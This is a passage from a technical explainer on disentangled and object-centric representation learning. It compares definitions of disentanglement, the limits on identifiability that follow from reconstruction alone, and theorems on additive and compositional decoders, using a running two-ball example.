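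Suppose each pair of pictures of the two balls shows the red ball in the same place and the blue ball in two different places. The red ball's position is then the content. If the second picture moved both balls, both positions would be style, and the content would be empty, since nothing else varies. The person who chooses the distortions therefore also chooses what counts as content and what counts as style.

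### Independent coordinates

An older approach ignores the true latents and calls a code disentangled when its coordinates are statistically independent. Anyone can check this from the codes alone, which helps when the true latents are unknown. On the running example, however, the criterion favours the wrong code. Code B splits both balls but passes, because its numbers are the four true coordinates, which vary independently. Code A separates the balls but fails, because x2 + y2 can equal 2 only if x2 − y2 is 0.

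If independence is required only between slots, Code A passes, but so does Code B, because the pair of horizontal positions is independent of the pair of vertical ones. The rotation by a varying angle described earlier is a more serious problem. If it is applied to the pair (x1, x2) instead of to one ball's position, the two new numbers are still independent and uniform, although each mixes the two balls.

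Some correct codes also fail the criterion. If the training pictures never show both balls in the upper half at once, the true heights are dependent, so a model that recovers them exactly does not have independent coordinates. Brady and colleagues (2023) likewise reject statistical independence as a test of what counts as an object, because a cup and a table tend to occur together but are still separate objects.

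### Symmetries

Higgins, Amos and colleagues (*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, 2018) start from changes to the world rather than a list of factors. Their example is a grid on which a single object can move up, down, left or right and step through a circle of colours. An object that moves off one edge reappears at the opposite one. These changes form a group, a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo. The group splits into three subgroups: horizontal moves, vertical moves and colour changes. Each subgroup changes only one aspect of the object.

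Let h send states of the world to codes, as in the two-ball example. A code is disentangled with respect to a given split of the group if three conditions hold:

- Every transformation g of the world has a counterpart that acts on codes.
- Transforming the world and then encoding gives the same result as encoding and then transforming the code, so h(g·w) = g·h(w) for every state w.
- The code divides into parts, each of which changes under one subgroup and stays fixed under all the others.

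Higgins and colleagues trained an existing neural network on pictures of such a grid. Each subgroup shifted roughly one number in the learned code, but the code lost the circular structure because its numbers ran along a line. They also define a stricter, linear version, in which each transformation must act on the code as a matrix. A code that stores each quantity as a point on a circle meets this requirement, since each step is then a rotation.

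This definition leaves the coding inside each part as free as the coding inside a slot. Colour may be one hue or three numbers for red, green and blue, and position may use any rotated axes. However, the parts depend on how the group is split, and a group can be split in several ways. Suppose the two balls can move anywhere on an unlimited plane, so that every shift is possible. Splitting the shifts into those of the red ball and those of the blue ball makes Code A's slots the right parts, at least as a grouping. But the same shifts can also be split into those that move both balls equally and those that move them by opposite amounts. The first type changes only the sums in Code C and the second changes only the differences, so Code C is disentangled with respect to that split.

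Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that a group may split into subgroups that mix colour with position, and that a valid split can be unhelpful. Their example of an unhelpful split is a cycle of four positions, which does not split as they suggest, but a cycle of six does. One can record a column numbered 0 to 5 as its parity and its remainder after division by three. Moving three columns changes only the parity, and moving two columns changes only the remainder. Higgins and colleagues assume that the world has a natural split and suggest that an agent could discover it by acting. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) develops this suggestion and argues that interaction is necessary.

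The approach settles whether an object's orientation in three dimensions is one part or three, which a list of factors leaves open. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from the same turns in the opposite order. The group of rotations in three dimensions therefore does not split into one subgroup per axis, and orientation has to stay in a single part. A program that draws the object may take three angles as inputs, so counting its inputs would suggest three separate factors.

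### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

A third family of definitions is based on prediction. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) builds on three properties that Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018. To measure them, one trains a probe, a second model that predicts the K true latents from the code, and records in a matrix R how much learned number i contributes to predicting latent j. Each column of R sums to 1.

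Disentanglement, in this narrower sense, is high when each learned number helps to predict only one latent. The score of number i is

D_i = 1 + Σ_j P_ij log_K P_ij,

where P_ij is row i of R rescaled to sum to 1. It is 1 if the number matters for a single latent and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score D is an average weighted by each number's total importance. Completeness, C, applies the same formula to the columns, so it is high when each latent needs only one learned number. Informativeness, I, is 1 minus the probe's error.

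All three running codes allow perfect prediction, so I = 1 for each. Code B also has D = C = 1. In Code A, x2 + y2 and x2 − y2 each matter equally for predicting x2 and y2, so each scores 0.5. The other two numbers score 1, so D = C = 0.75. Code C has D = C = 0.5. Code B, which splits the balls, again ranks first. Adding up the importances by slot and by ball would instead give Code A a score of 1 and the other two 0.

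Eastwood and colleagues prove how these scores relate to the standards in the table. If D = C = 1 and the code has as many numbers as there are latents, R is a permutation matrix. If the probe also predicts perfectly, is linear, and all variables have mean 0 and variance 1, the code equals the latents up to order and sign. If the perfect probe is instead an invertible, differentiable nonlinear function, the code equals them up to coordinate-wise re-coding. The nonlinear result also requires R_ij to be zero exactly when the probe ignores number i in predicting latent j. Measures based on average performance can easily violate this condition, because a number that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts may have no importance on average even though the probe uses it.

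They add a fourth property, explicitness (E), which is 1 when the simplest probe predicts as well as any other. If the simplest probe is linear, I = E = 1 guarantees recovery up to an invertible linear map, which is close to the guarantee in the affine row of the table.

Zhang and Sugiyama (2023), in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement*, use small counterexamples to examine whether all these properties are needed. They call a code modular if each part of it depends on at most one factor, and explicit, in a looser sense than above, if the factors can be recovered from it. A code that is always zero is modular, but the factors can't be recovered from it. A rotation of all the latents together is explicit but mixes them. If a code copies every latent into every slot, a person can read each ball from its own slot, but the code is not modular. Zhang and Sugiyama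 prove that when a code is both modular and explicit, each factor can always be read from its own part, so completeness in that sense need not be required separately. They conclude that modularity and explicitness should define disentanglement, and show that the symmetry definition has the same structure, with maps that respect transformations in place of ordinary functions.

The two properties are the "only" and "all" requirements of the slot-wise definition. Otherwise, the definitions differ only slightly. Zhang and Sugiyama match the i-th part to the i-th factor, with no permutation. They also allow a code that stores one factor twice, which the slot-wise definition's condition on slot sizes rules out.

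### Whose factors are the true ones?

Every standard in the table compares a code with the true latents, but there may not be a single true set. The 2026 paper by Lachapelle and colleagues assumes that a true decoder captures the natural factors of variation, and calls this assumption "the very basis for a mathematical definition of disentanglement". The symmetry approach has a similar starting point. *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence* (2022) restates the approach with transformations that act on "a set of hypothetical ground truth abstract states of our world".

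Joshi and colleagues give a physical example of the difficulty. A current I flows through a resistor at ambient temperature T, and instruments record the circuit's state. The resistance is R = R0(1 + α(T − T0)), where R0 is the resistance at a reference temperature T0 and α is a property of the material. The voltage is V = IR. All four quantities are measurable, but only two can vary freely. A learner that knows no physics may find a feature that tracks V, and that feature is correct even though I and R determine V.

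Suppose one physicist takes current and resistance (I, R) as the true latents and another takes current and voltage (I, V). Since V = IR, the first finds that V mixes two factors, and the second finds the same of R, which equals V/I. Each would judge the other's code entangled under the coordinate-wise standard, and no measurement shows that either choice is better. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level of description depends on the task and that the representation alone does not determine it.

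The slot-wise definition removes part of this disagreement. If the whole circuit is one slot, a diffeomorphism maps (I, R) to (I, V) as long as the current is never zero, so both physicists are right. But people can still disagree about how to group variables into slots. Someone who treated the horizontal positions as one slot and the vertical positions as the other would call Code B perfectly disentangled and Code A entangled.

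The grouping can be a fact about the generator rather than a matter of preference. Suppose the picture must be a sum of images, one per slot. Grouping by ball satisfies this, since the picture is the red ball's image plus the blue ball's. Code B violates it by splitting the red ball's horizontal position from its vertical position. To see why, consider the pixel at the ball's centre in four pictures, the first with the ball in its original place, the second with it moved well to the right, the third with it moved well up, and the fourth with it moved both right and up. If the picture were a sum of a horizontal and a vertical part, the pixel's brightness in the first and fourth pictures would add up to the same total as in the second and third. But only the first picture has red at that pixel, so the totals differ.

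Choosing a grouping therefore involves a trade-off, described by Lachapelle and colleagues (2023). A finer grouping gives a stronger guarantee about what the model recovers, but fewer decoders satisfy the restriction. If each slot holds only one number, a sum of the slots' images cannot represent a ball that moves in two directions. Putting everything in one slot allows the sum to represent any image but makes the guarantee empty. Lachapelle and colleagues expect the best choice to depend on the application, and they leave open whether a model could learn the grouping from data.

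The definition can also be read as a claim about agreement between models, since any two models that satisfy it are equivalent. One can value that agreement without believing that the world has a unique list of factors. It remains open whether the assumptions select the units that people care about. Brady and colleagues (2023) note that there is no agreed definition of an object. They connect their own conditions to the principle, from the psychology of perception, that people tend to see things that move together as one object.

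This reply does not work for the circuit. A thermometer reads T, an ammeter I and a voltmeter V, and two physical laws relate the three readings. Whichever two quantities we take as the factors, the instrument for the third responds to both. No choice of factors gives each instrument a single factor, so an assumption of that kind cannot tell us which two to choose.

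## Why can a model reconstruct every image and still mix the slots?

Reconstruction error compares pictures with pictures, and very different codes can lead to the same pictures. As explained earlier, the true generator f and any invertible map v of the latents give a second model that produces the same pictures. For the two balls, let v be a diffeomorphism that takes four numbers to four numbers. The second model then has the encoder and decoder

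ĝ = v⁻¹∘f⁻¹ and f̂ = f∘v.

The encoder recovers the four true coordinates and scrambles them with v⁻¹. The decoder applies v to unscramble them, then renders the image. The reconstruction is exact for every choice of v, but the entanglement map is h = ĝ∘f = v⁻¹, so the code remains scrambled.

Code C, for example, encodes the scene (0.5, −0.5, 0.2, 0.6) as the slots ẑ_1 = (0.7, 0.1) and ẑ_2 = (0.3, −1.1). The decoder takes half the sum of 0.7 and 0.3 to get x1 = 0.5, and half their difference to get x2 = 0.2. It finds the heights in the same way and draws both balls in the right places, although neither slot alone gives the position of either ball.

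If a model without surplus dimensions reconstructs every training picture perfectly, then f̂(ĝ(x)) = x for all of them. Substituting x = f(z) and writing h = ĝ∘f gives f̂(h(z)) = f(z). So h is one-to-one, and f̂ equals f∘h⁻¹ on the codes. Each invertible map h gives one such model, and all of them have zero reconstruction error.

Very few of these maps keep the slots separate. A linear map h on four numbers is a 4 × 4 matrix, and keeping the balls separate requires eight particular entries to be exactly zero. If the entries are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of this is zero. Training does not draw h at random, so a network may still separate the balls, but the reconstruction error cannot be the reason.

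### Matching the distribution of the latents

A researcher who knows how the true latents vary could accept only codes that vary in the same way. This test excludes Code C, whose numbers run from −2 to 2 instead of −1 to 1, but other codes that mix the balls pass it.

The simplest case is the bell-curve exception from linear independent component analysis. Suppose the four latents are independent, each follows the standard bell curve, and the drawing program squeezes each one into the range from −1 to 1 before placing the balls. Then z_1 and z_2 are independent slots of two numbers each. Rotate the pair by 45 degrees:

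ẑ_1 = (z_1 + z_2)/√2, ẑ_2 = (z_2 − z_1)/√2.

Apart from a scale factor and a sign, this is Code C. The joint density of the true latents is (2π)⁻² exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖² is the sum of the four squares, so it depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation preserves distances and volumes, so ẑ has the same density as z. Its four numbers are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, so its two slots are also independent. But each learned slot depends equally on both balls, and all four blocks of the Jacobian are invertible. As Forré notes, any orthogonal matrix (a rotation, possibly with a reflection) would also leave the density unchanged.

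When the generator may be nonlinear, other distributions have the same problem. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, describe a map that mixes the independent coordinates of any smooth distribution without changing the distribution. It replaces each coordinate with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution, rotates the resulting vector, and matches percentiles again to return each coordinate to its original distribution.

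Suppose the red ball in the running example is at x1 = 0.5 and the blue ball is at x2 = 0.2. These uniform coordinates are at the 75th and 60th percentiles of their range, which correspond to standard normal values of 0.674 and 0.253. The 45-degree rotation gives 0.656 and −0.298, which convert back to 0.49 and −0.23. If the blue ball now moves from x2 = 0.2 to x2 = 0.6, the two numbers become 0.72 and 0.09. The first number, which belongs to slot 1, has changed although the red ball has not moved. Treating the two heights the same way gives a code of four independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, like the true latents.

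### Independent codes that are still mixtures

In *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) studied the problem of finding an invertible map of the observations whose outputs are statistically independent. They proved that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions, and they described how to construct families of them. Hyvärinen and colleagues trace the construction to work by Darmois in 1952.

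The construction handles the observed numbers one at a time. The first output is the percentile of the first number. The second is the percentile of the second number among all cases that share the same first number. Whatever the first number is, this percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, so it is independent of the first output. Each later output is the percentile of its number among the cases that agree on all the earlier numbers. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), which retells the proof, describes this as a generalisation of Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation, the procedure that makes vectors perpendicular one after another.

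A small example shows how the outputs can be independent without being the sources. Let s1 and s2 be independent waiting times, each following the exponential distribution with mean 1, and suppose the observations are their total s = s1 + s2 and the first time s1. The joint density of s1 and s2 is exp(−s1 − s2), which is the same for every way of dividing a given total. So, given s, the first time is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and s, and its percentile is s1/s. Converting both percentiles into exponential variables gives

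t1 = s − ln(1 + s), t2 = ln(s/s2).

These are independent and exponential with mean 1, like the sources, but each depends on both s1 and s2. If s1 and s2 are both 1, then t1 is about 0.90 and t2 about 0.69. The observations were a linear mixture of non-Gaussian sources, so a method restricted to linear maps would have recovered s1 and s2, but the same data become ambiguous once nonlinear maps are allowed. The 1999 paper also proposed an identifiable version of the problem, which Hyvärinen describes in *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, as strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

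The two-ball pictures have the same difficulty. If we apply the construction to the four numbers of Code C in order, the first output depends only on x1 + x2 and the second only on y1 + y2. Slot 1 therefore still holds only sums across the balls, even though all four outputs are independent and uniform. Gresele and colleagues point out that the construction gives independent outputs even when the sources depend on one another.

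### The 2019 impossibility theorem

The problem came up again two decades later in research on disentanglement in neural networks. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved that, for two or more independent latents with a joint density, infinitely many one-to-one maps send the support to itself, leave the distribution unchanged, and make every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The percentile map above is one such map when its rotation matrix has no zero entries. For four latents, an example is a matrix whose entries are all 1/2 or −1/2.

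Suppose a learning method returns a code that separates the true latents z perfectly. Let ẑ be one of the scrambled versions of z, and define a second generator that unscrambles ẑ and then draws the picture. Both generators produce the same pictures with the same frequencies, so a method that receives only pictures must return the same code for both. But a code that separates z must mix ẑ, so the method fails for at least one of the two generators.

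The conclusion depends on accepting the second generator as a real possibility. In the two-ball example, each of its four controls moves both balls. A person would reject that description of the scene because of an idea of what objects are like, and that idea does not come from the frequencies of the pictures. Locatello and colleagues do not consider the task hopeless, but they argue that a method needs inductive biases, meaning built-in preferences for some solutions over others, that suit the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that the theorem holds even with infinite data but ignores any structure real generators may have. The theorem formally covers only independent coordinates, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

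### What a large training study found

Locatello and colleagues also tested whether the methods in use at the time had suitable preferences in practice. All six were variants of the variational autoencoder, whose encoder returns a bell curve for each number in the code and whose training penalises departures from a fixed standard distribution. The variants change the penalty in ways intended to make the numbers in the code independent. The study trained 12,600 models, one for each combination of six methods, six penalty strengths, 50 random starts and seven sets of simple images. It then rated them with six disentanglement scores, all of which apply to individual coordinates rather than slots.

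As intended, stronger penalties generally made codes drawn from the bell curves less correlated. But the centres of the curves, which people normally use as the representation, usually became more correlated, except with one method. The choice of method explained on average only 37% of the variance in the disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random start accounted for the rest. Models with a poor setting and a lucky start often scored higher than models with a good setting and an unlucky start.

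Someone without labels also had no reliable way to find the good models. Locatello and colleagues checked whether the reconstruction error, or other quantities computable without labels, predicted the disentanglement scores, and found no clear pattern. They also chose settings using labelled data and compared the resulting model with a randomly chosen one. The chosen settings did at least as well in 80.7% of trials when the data set and the score stayed the same, in 59.3% when the data set changed, and in 54.9%, which is close to chance, when both changed.

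These results come from testing the methods of 2018 on toy images, with six penalty strengths fixed in advance. An extended version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), covered more than 14,000 models on eight data sets and reached the same conclusions.

Later work mostly added information or restricted the generator. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the model "seriously unidentifiable" when the observations are independent samples with no order in time, and removes the ambiguity with a second observed variable, such as a time stamp or a class label. The sources must be independent given that variable. Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, derives that the number of samples this approach needs grows in proportion to the number of latents and shrinks as the second variable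 becomes more informative. In the simulations, however, the accuracy of trained networks hardly improved with more samples. Gresele and colleagues instead restrict the generator by requiring the sources to influence the observations in unrelated ways, which they express as perpendicular columns in the generator's Jacobian.

### Rotations that some experiments do not detect

Extra information helps only if it conflicts with the unwanted codes. In the bell-curve version of the two balls, suppose a second, labelled batch of pictures has the red ball's position spread twice as widely in every direction. The red ball's coordinates now have variance 4 and the blue ball's still have variance 1, so under the 45-degree rotation the horizontal numbers in the two learned slots have covariance (1 − 4)/2 = −1.5. A researcher who knows that the balls vary independently can reject this code because its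 slots are correlated.

Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, give a code that such an experiment does not expose. Their subject is systems with feedback, such as power grids and markets, which people observe only through unknown sensors, but the result applies to any blocks of latents with isotropic bell curves, that is, bell curves that spread equally in all directions. For the two balls, it allows the code

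ẑ_1 = R(‖z_2‖²) z_1, ẑ_2 = z_2,

where R(t) rotates a position by t radians about the centre. For each fixed position of the blue ball, the code only rotates the red ball's position, and a rotation does not change an isotropic distribution. So ẑ_1 has the same distribution as z_1 and remains independent of ẑ_2. The same is true after the red ball's spread doubles in every direction, since the new distribution is still isotropic.

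Slot 1 still depends on the blue ball, as in the earlier code that rotated the red ball's position by x2 radians. Dadgostari and Nazemi show that the angle can be any smooth, non-constant function of ‖z_2‖², and that only the rotated block needs to contain two or more numbers.

They also describe rotations within one block whose angle depends on that block's distance from the centre, which the slot-wise definition permits. An experiment that spread the red ball's positions only horizontally would break the symmetry and could expose the cross-slot rotation. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that labelled experiments on single blocks identify independent blocks under further conditions, but they leave the general nonlinear case open.

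### A decoder with the right structure can fail too

A model can reconstruct every image and still mix the slots even if its decoder is additive, meaning that it computes one image from each slot and adds them up. Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) give a counterexample. Suppose the true generator is linear, f(z) = Az, where the columns of the matrix A are linearly independent. For any invertible matrix V, take the decoder f̂(ẑ) = AVẑ and the encoder ĝ(x) = V⁻¹A⁺x, where A⁺ is a matrix satisfying A⁺A = I. The reconstruction is exact, and the decoder is additive because a matrix times a vector is always a sum of contributions, one from each slot's entries. The learned slots are ẑ = V⁻¹z, so they can be any invertible linear mixture of the true ones.

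Two lamps that light a wall make this concrete. Let s1 and s2 be the brightnesses of the lamps, and let a1 and a2 be the images of the wall under each lamp alone at unit brightness. Light adds, so the photograph is x = s1·a1 + s2·a2. A model may store the sum s1 + s2 in one slot and the difference s1 − s2 in the other, since

x = (s1 + s2)·(a1 + a2)/2 + (s1 − s2)·(a1 − a2)/2.

This decoder is also additive, because it sums two images, each controlled by one slot. It reconstructs every photograph perfectly, but turning up the first lamp changes both slots.

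The trick does not work for the moving balls. With Code C, the red ball's position is half the sum of the two slots, and a picture of a ball at the sum of two positions is not what you get by adding pictures of the ball at each position. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that additive decoders separate the slots when the generator is nonlinear enough, a condition the linear generator does not meet.

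### The two-ball experiment

Lachapelle and colleagues trained models on two-ball images to test whether the restriction matters in practice. They compared an additive decoder with an unrestricted one. The unrestricted decoder passed the whole code through a single network, while the additive decoder had a separate copy of that network for each slot and summed the outputs. Both models used the same encoder and training settings, and the only loss was the reconstruction error.

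There were three sets of scenes:

- **Heights only.** This is the set with the L-shaped support described earlier, with 20,000 training images.
- **Both coordinates, independent.** The four coordinates were drawn independently and uniformly for 50,000 images.
- **Both coordinates, dependent.** The second ball appeared in either the top-left or the bottom-right quarter, depending on the position of the first.

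In the second and third sets, the researchers rejected pictures in which one ball hid part of the other, because an additive decoder cannot draw them. Rejecting them makes the coordinates in the second set slightly dependent as well.

The matching score measures how well each learned slot predicts its best-matching ball, with 100 as the maximum. An unrestricted decoder has no built-in grouping of its four numbers into slots, so its score is the best over all possible pairings. The table shows each model's average score over training runs from 10 random starts, with standard errors.

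| Scenes | Unrestricted decoder | Additive decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Heights only | 70.6 ± 5.2 | 91.5 ± 3.6 |
| Heights only, held-out pictures with both balls high | 73.7 ± 4.6 | 89.5 ± 5.0 |
| Both coordinates, independent | 53.9 ± 7.6 | 92.2 ± 4.9 |
| Both coordinates, dependent | 78.1 ± 2.9 | 99.9 ± 0.02 |

Both decoders had very small reconstruction errors, which would not have revealed the difference between them. On the independent scenes, the average error was 0.02 for the unrestricted decoder and 0.03 for the additive one, so choosing the model with the lower error would have selected the one that mixed the balls. On the dependent scenes, the average error was 0.02 for the unrestricted decoder and 0.01 for the additive one.

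The score of 78.1 probably overstates the performance of the unrestricted decoder. When one ball's position depends on the other's, a slot that holds the wrong ball still predicts the right one to some extent. If we ignore the rejected pictures, the first ball's position alone accounts for about 74% of the variance in the second ball's position.

Lachapelle and colleagues also moved one ball along one axis at a time and recorded which numbers in the code changed. In the additive model with the median score, at most two of the four numbers changed, as expected when each ball has its own slot, but more than two changed in the corresponding unrestricted model.

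The additive decoder did not succeed from every initialisation, and a few bad runs account for most of its standard error. In the worst run on the independent scenes, the model drew only one of the two balls. Because that run failed to reconstruct the images, the theorem does not apply to its slots. In the worst run on the heights, the learned codes fell into separate pieces, although the true heights form a single connected set. The unrestricted decoder mixed the balls on the independent scenes even in its best run.

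## What must be assumed for perfect reconstruction to separate the slots?

Additive decoders separated the two balls in most training runs, but they cannot separate two lamps that light the same wall. So whether perfect reconstruction separates the slots depends on the scene as well as the model. Theorems on this question make an assumption about the true generator f and require the learned decoder f̂ to obey a matching restriction, which a researcher can build into the decoder or train for.

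### One pixel, one object

The simplest restriction comes from Brady and colleagues (2023). For a scene z, let I_k(z) be the set of pixels that respond to slot k, meaning that their derivative with respect to at least one number in z_k is not zero. (A pixel here is any one of the 12,288 numbers in the image.) A generator is compositional if no pixel ever responds to two slots:

I_k(z) ∩ I_j(z) = ∅ for all k ≠ j and every scene z.

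The sets can change from scene to scene, as they must when objects move. The two-ball generator is compositional because each ball stays in its own half. It would still be compositional if both balls could move anywhere in the picture, as long as their soft edges never touched.

Requiring the learned decoder to be compositional excludes Code C, which stores sums and differences across the balls. Suppose a pixel on the edge of the red ball changes at rate a with x1. Under Code C, x1 is half the sum of the first numbers in the two slots, so the pixel changes at rate a/2 with each of them. It therefore depends on both slots, which is not allowed in a compositional decoder.

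### What holds an object together

Code B, which puts the two horizontal positions in one slot and the two vertical positions in the other, is harder to exclude. If the picture showed four separate bars instead of the balls, with brightnesses giving x1, y1, x2 and y2, the decoder for Code B would light the x1 and x2 bars from one slot and the y1 and y2 bars from the other. Nothing in the picture would tie the x1 bar to the y1 bar. The reconstruction would be perfect and no pixel would respond to both slots, so these two conditions would not exclude Code B.

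Brady and colleagues rule out such displays with a condition on ranks. The rank of a matrix is its number of linearly independent rows. For a group S of pixels, let J_S(z) be the rows of the generator's Jacobian that belong to S. Its rank counts the independent ways in which small changes to the latents can alter those pixels. Two groups S1 and S2 are independent if

rank J_{S1∪S2}(z) = rank J_{S1}(z) + rank J_{S2}(z),

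and dependent if the left side is smaller. A generator is irreducible if, in every scene and for every slot, any division of the slot's pixels into two non-empty groups gives dependent groups.

On the bar display, each pixel of the x1 bar has a row (c, 0) in the columns for x1 and y1, and each pixel of the y1 bar has a row (0, c). Each bar's rows have rank 1 and the two sets together have rank 2, so the bars are independent and the display is reducible.

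A round ball, by contrast, is irreducible. A pixel on its right-hand edge responds only to horizontal movement, with a row proportional to (1, 0), and a pixel at the top has a row proportional to (0, 1). A pixel on the upper right, halfway between them, responds equally to both movements, with a row proportional to (1, 1). The rows for all the ball's pixels together have rank 2. If they split into two independent groups, each group would have rank 1, so all its rows would be parallel. The three rows above point in different directions, so they cannot fit into two such groups. Code B fails on the ball because the ball is irreducible. The upper-right pixel responds to x1 in slot 1 and to y1 in slot 2, so the decoder is not compositional.

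The rank condition also rules out a less obvious case, in which the red ball's two bars show x1 + y1 and x1 − y1. Every pixel now responds to both coordinates, but the rows are proportional to (1, 1) in one bar and (1, −1) in the other, so the two bars' ranks still sum to the total rank and the display is reducible. Irreducibility also requires an object with more than one latent to affect more pixels than it has latents. If three latents affected only three pixels, the three rows would have to be independent, and each pixel would form its own group.

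Brady and colleagues use ranks instead of correlations because the question concerns a single scene. Matthes and colleagues describe the same idea with a graph that links two latent numbers whenever some pixel responds to both. The objects are the graph's connected components. For the two balls, x1 is linked to y1 and x2 to y2. No change of coordinates produces more than two components. Code C produces only one, because a diagonal edge pixel responds to all four of the code's numbers.

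### The theorem and its proof

Suppose the true generator f is a compositional and irreducible diffeomorphism with K slots of M numbers each. Theorem 1 of Brady and colleagues states that if the encoder ĝ is a diffeomorphism and its inverse f̂ is compositional, then each learned slot is a diffeomorphic function of exactly one true slot. The latents may depend on one another in any way, as long as every combination of values can occur.

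The proof uses three facts about ranks:

- Any group of pixels has the same rank under f and f̂. Since f = f̂∘h, the two Jacobians differ only by the factor Dh, which is invertible.
- Under a compositional generator, pixels that all respond to the same slot have rank at most M, and the slot's pixels together have rank exactly M.
- Under a compositional generator, the ranks of pixel groups that respond to different slots add up.

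For the two balls, M is 2. Suppose, for contradiction, that learned slot 1 draws some pixels of the red ball and some of the blue one.

Because slot 1 draws pixels from both balls, it cannot draw the whole red ball. Under f, the red ball's pixels have rank 2 and any blue pixel adds at least 1, so together they have rank at least 3. But if slot 1 drew the whole red ball, all these pixels would respond to slot 1 under f̂, which allows a rank of at most 2. By the same argument, slot 1 cannot draw the whole blue ball.

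The red ball's pixels now fall into two non-empty groups, those that slot 1 draws and those that it does not. Because the ball is irreducible, the ranks of the two groups add up to more than 2. Under f̂, different slots draw the two groups, so the rank of the whole ball equals that sum. But under f, the same pixels have rank 2, which is a contradiction. Slot 1 therefore draws pixels of only one ball.

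The argument applies to every learned slot. No learned slot can draw only pixels that neither ball affects, because the rank of those pixels would be zero under f and positive under f̂. There are as many learned slots as balls, so each ball is drawn by exactly one learned slot.

The last step moves from pixels to latents. Suppose learned slot 2 draws the blue ball. We need to show that its contents, ẑ_2, don't change when the red ball moves. By the chain rule, the response of slot 2's pixels to the red ball is the product of two matrices, one for how these pixels respond to ẑ_2 and one for how ẑ_2 responds to z_1. The product is zero because these pixels belong to the blue ball. The first matrix has M independent columns, so it can't send a non-zero change to zero. The second matrix must therefore be zero, which means ẑ_2 doesn't respond to the red ball. The same argument applies to the other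 slots, so the Jacobian of h passes the block test in every scene. A further argument, based on the shape of the latent space, shows that the matching never switches.

Brady and colleagues conjecture that the converse also holds, so that if f is compositional and the learned slots match the true ones, f̂ is compositional too. This follows from the earlier observation that re-coding a slot never changes which slot a pixel responds to.

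The proof assumes that each learned slot has exactly M numbers. With four numbers per slot, slot 1 could store both balls and generate the whole picture while slot 2 stored nothing. The decoder would be compositional and the reconstruction perfect, because a rank of 4 would no longer exceed the limit. A spare number can also hold a copy of another object's position that the decoder ignores. Brady and colleagues suggest that this happens in the object-centric models in common use.

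### A penalty for sharing pixels

To turn the restriction into a training objective, Brady and colleagues define the compositional contrast of a decoder:

C(f̂, ẑ) = Σ_n Σ_{k<j} ‖∂f̂_n/∂ẑ_k‖ · ‖∂f̂_n/∂ẑ_j‖.

For each pixel n, the contrast multiplies the strengths of the pixel's responses to two different slots, then sums these products over all pairs of slots and all pixels. It is zero in every scene exactly when the decoder is compositional. The second theorem is that, for a compositional and irreducible generator, an encoder and decoder separate the slots if the expected value of the reconstruction error plus λ times the contrast is zero, for any λ > 0.

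Each edge pixel of the red ball has a total response of strength 1. If the code stores the true slots, the contrast is zero. Under Code C, each of these pixels responds with strength 1/2 to both slots and contributes 1/4 to the contrast. Under Code B, the contribution is zero at the top, bottom and sides and 1/2 on the diagonals, averaging about 0.32 around the edge.

The contrast has two practical weaknesses. First, it depends on the scale of the code. Doubling every number in Code C halves the responses and cuts the penalty to a quarter, although the slots are as mixed as before. Brady and colleagues report that this scale dependence did no harm when they trained with the contrast, but they use rescaled versions to compare finished models. Second, the contrast contains derivatives of the decoder, and training differentiates it again, which takes a lot of computation for large networks and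 images.

The 2024 paper by Brady and colleagues therefore uses a penalty that approximates the restriction and takes less compute. The paper's decoder is a transformer in which each pixel l assigns attention weights A_lk to the slots. These weights add up to 1 and determine how much the pixel draws on each slot. The penalty sums the products A_lj·A_lk over all pairs of slots, so it is zero only if every pixel attends to a single slot.

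### Additive decoders

The assumption that each pixel depends on at most one object is strict. If the red ball could pass in front of the blue one, most pixels would still show a single ball, but a pixel on the soft edge between them would mix the two and so depend on both. A translucent or reflective object violates the assumption over a larger area.

The additive decoders of Lachapelle and colleagues (2023) allow pixels to respond to several slots, provided that the slots' images add up:

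f(z) = f_1(z_1) + … + f_K(z_K).

A twice continuously differentiable compositional generator is always additive, but an additive one need not be compositional. For instance, the two lamps combine additively, but both affect every pixel of the wall. As that example showed, additivity alone is not enough for perfect reconstruction to separate the slots, so we also need to assume sufficient nonlinearity.

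For the two balls, the condition concerns the first and second derivatives of each ball's image. The red ball has two first derivatives, for x1 and y1, and three second derivatives, for x1 twice, y1 twice, and x1 with y1. The blue ball also has five, so there are ten derivatives, each a list of 12,288 numbers. The generator is sufficiently nonlinear if, in every training scene, no combination of these ten lists adds up to zero unless all its coefficients are zero. Lachapelle and colleagues checked this numerically for two coloured balls that move up and down. The condition fails for the lamps because their second derivatives are all zero.

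The condition works as follows. Let s be a number in learned slot 1 and t a number in learned slot 2. The learned decoder is additive, so its mixed second derivative with respect to s and t is zero. Since f̂(ẑ) = f(z), with z written as a function of ẑ, the chain rule turns this into an equation between images:

0 = Σ_a (∂f/∂z_a)(∂²z_a/∂s∂t) + Σ_{a,b} (∂²f/∂z_a∂z_b)(∂z_a/∂s)(∂z_b/∂t).

Terms that combine the two balls drop out because f is also additive. The remainder is a combination of the ten derivative images, so every coefficient must be zero. The coefficient of the second derivative with respect to x1 gives

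(∂x1/∂s)(∂x1/∂t) = 0,

so x1 can't depend on both s and t. Code C violates this, since x1 changes at rate 1/2 with the first number in each slot. The coefficient of the mixed derivative for x1 and y1 gives

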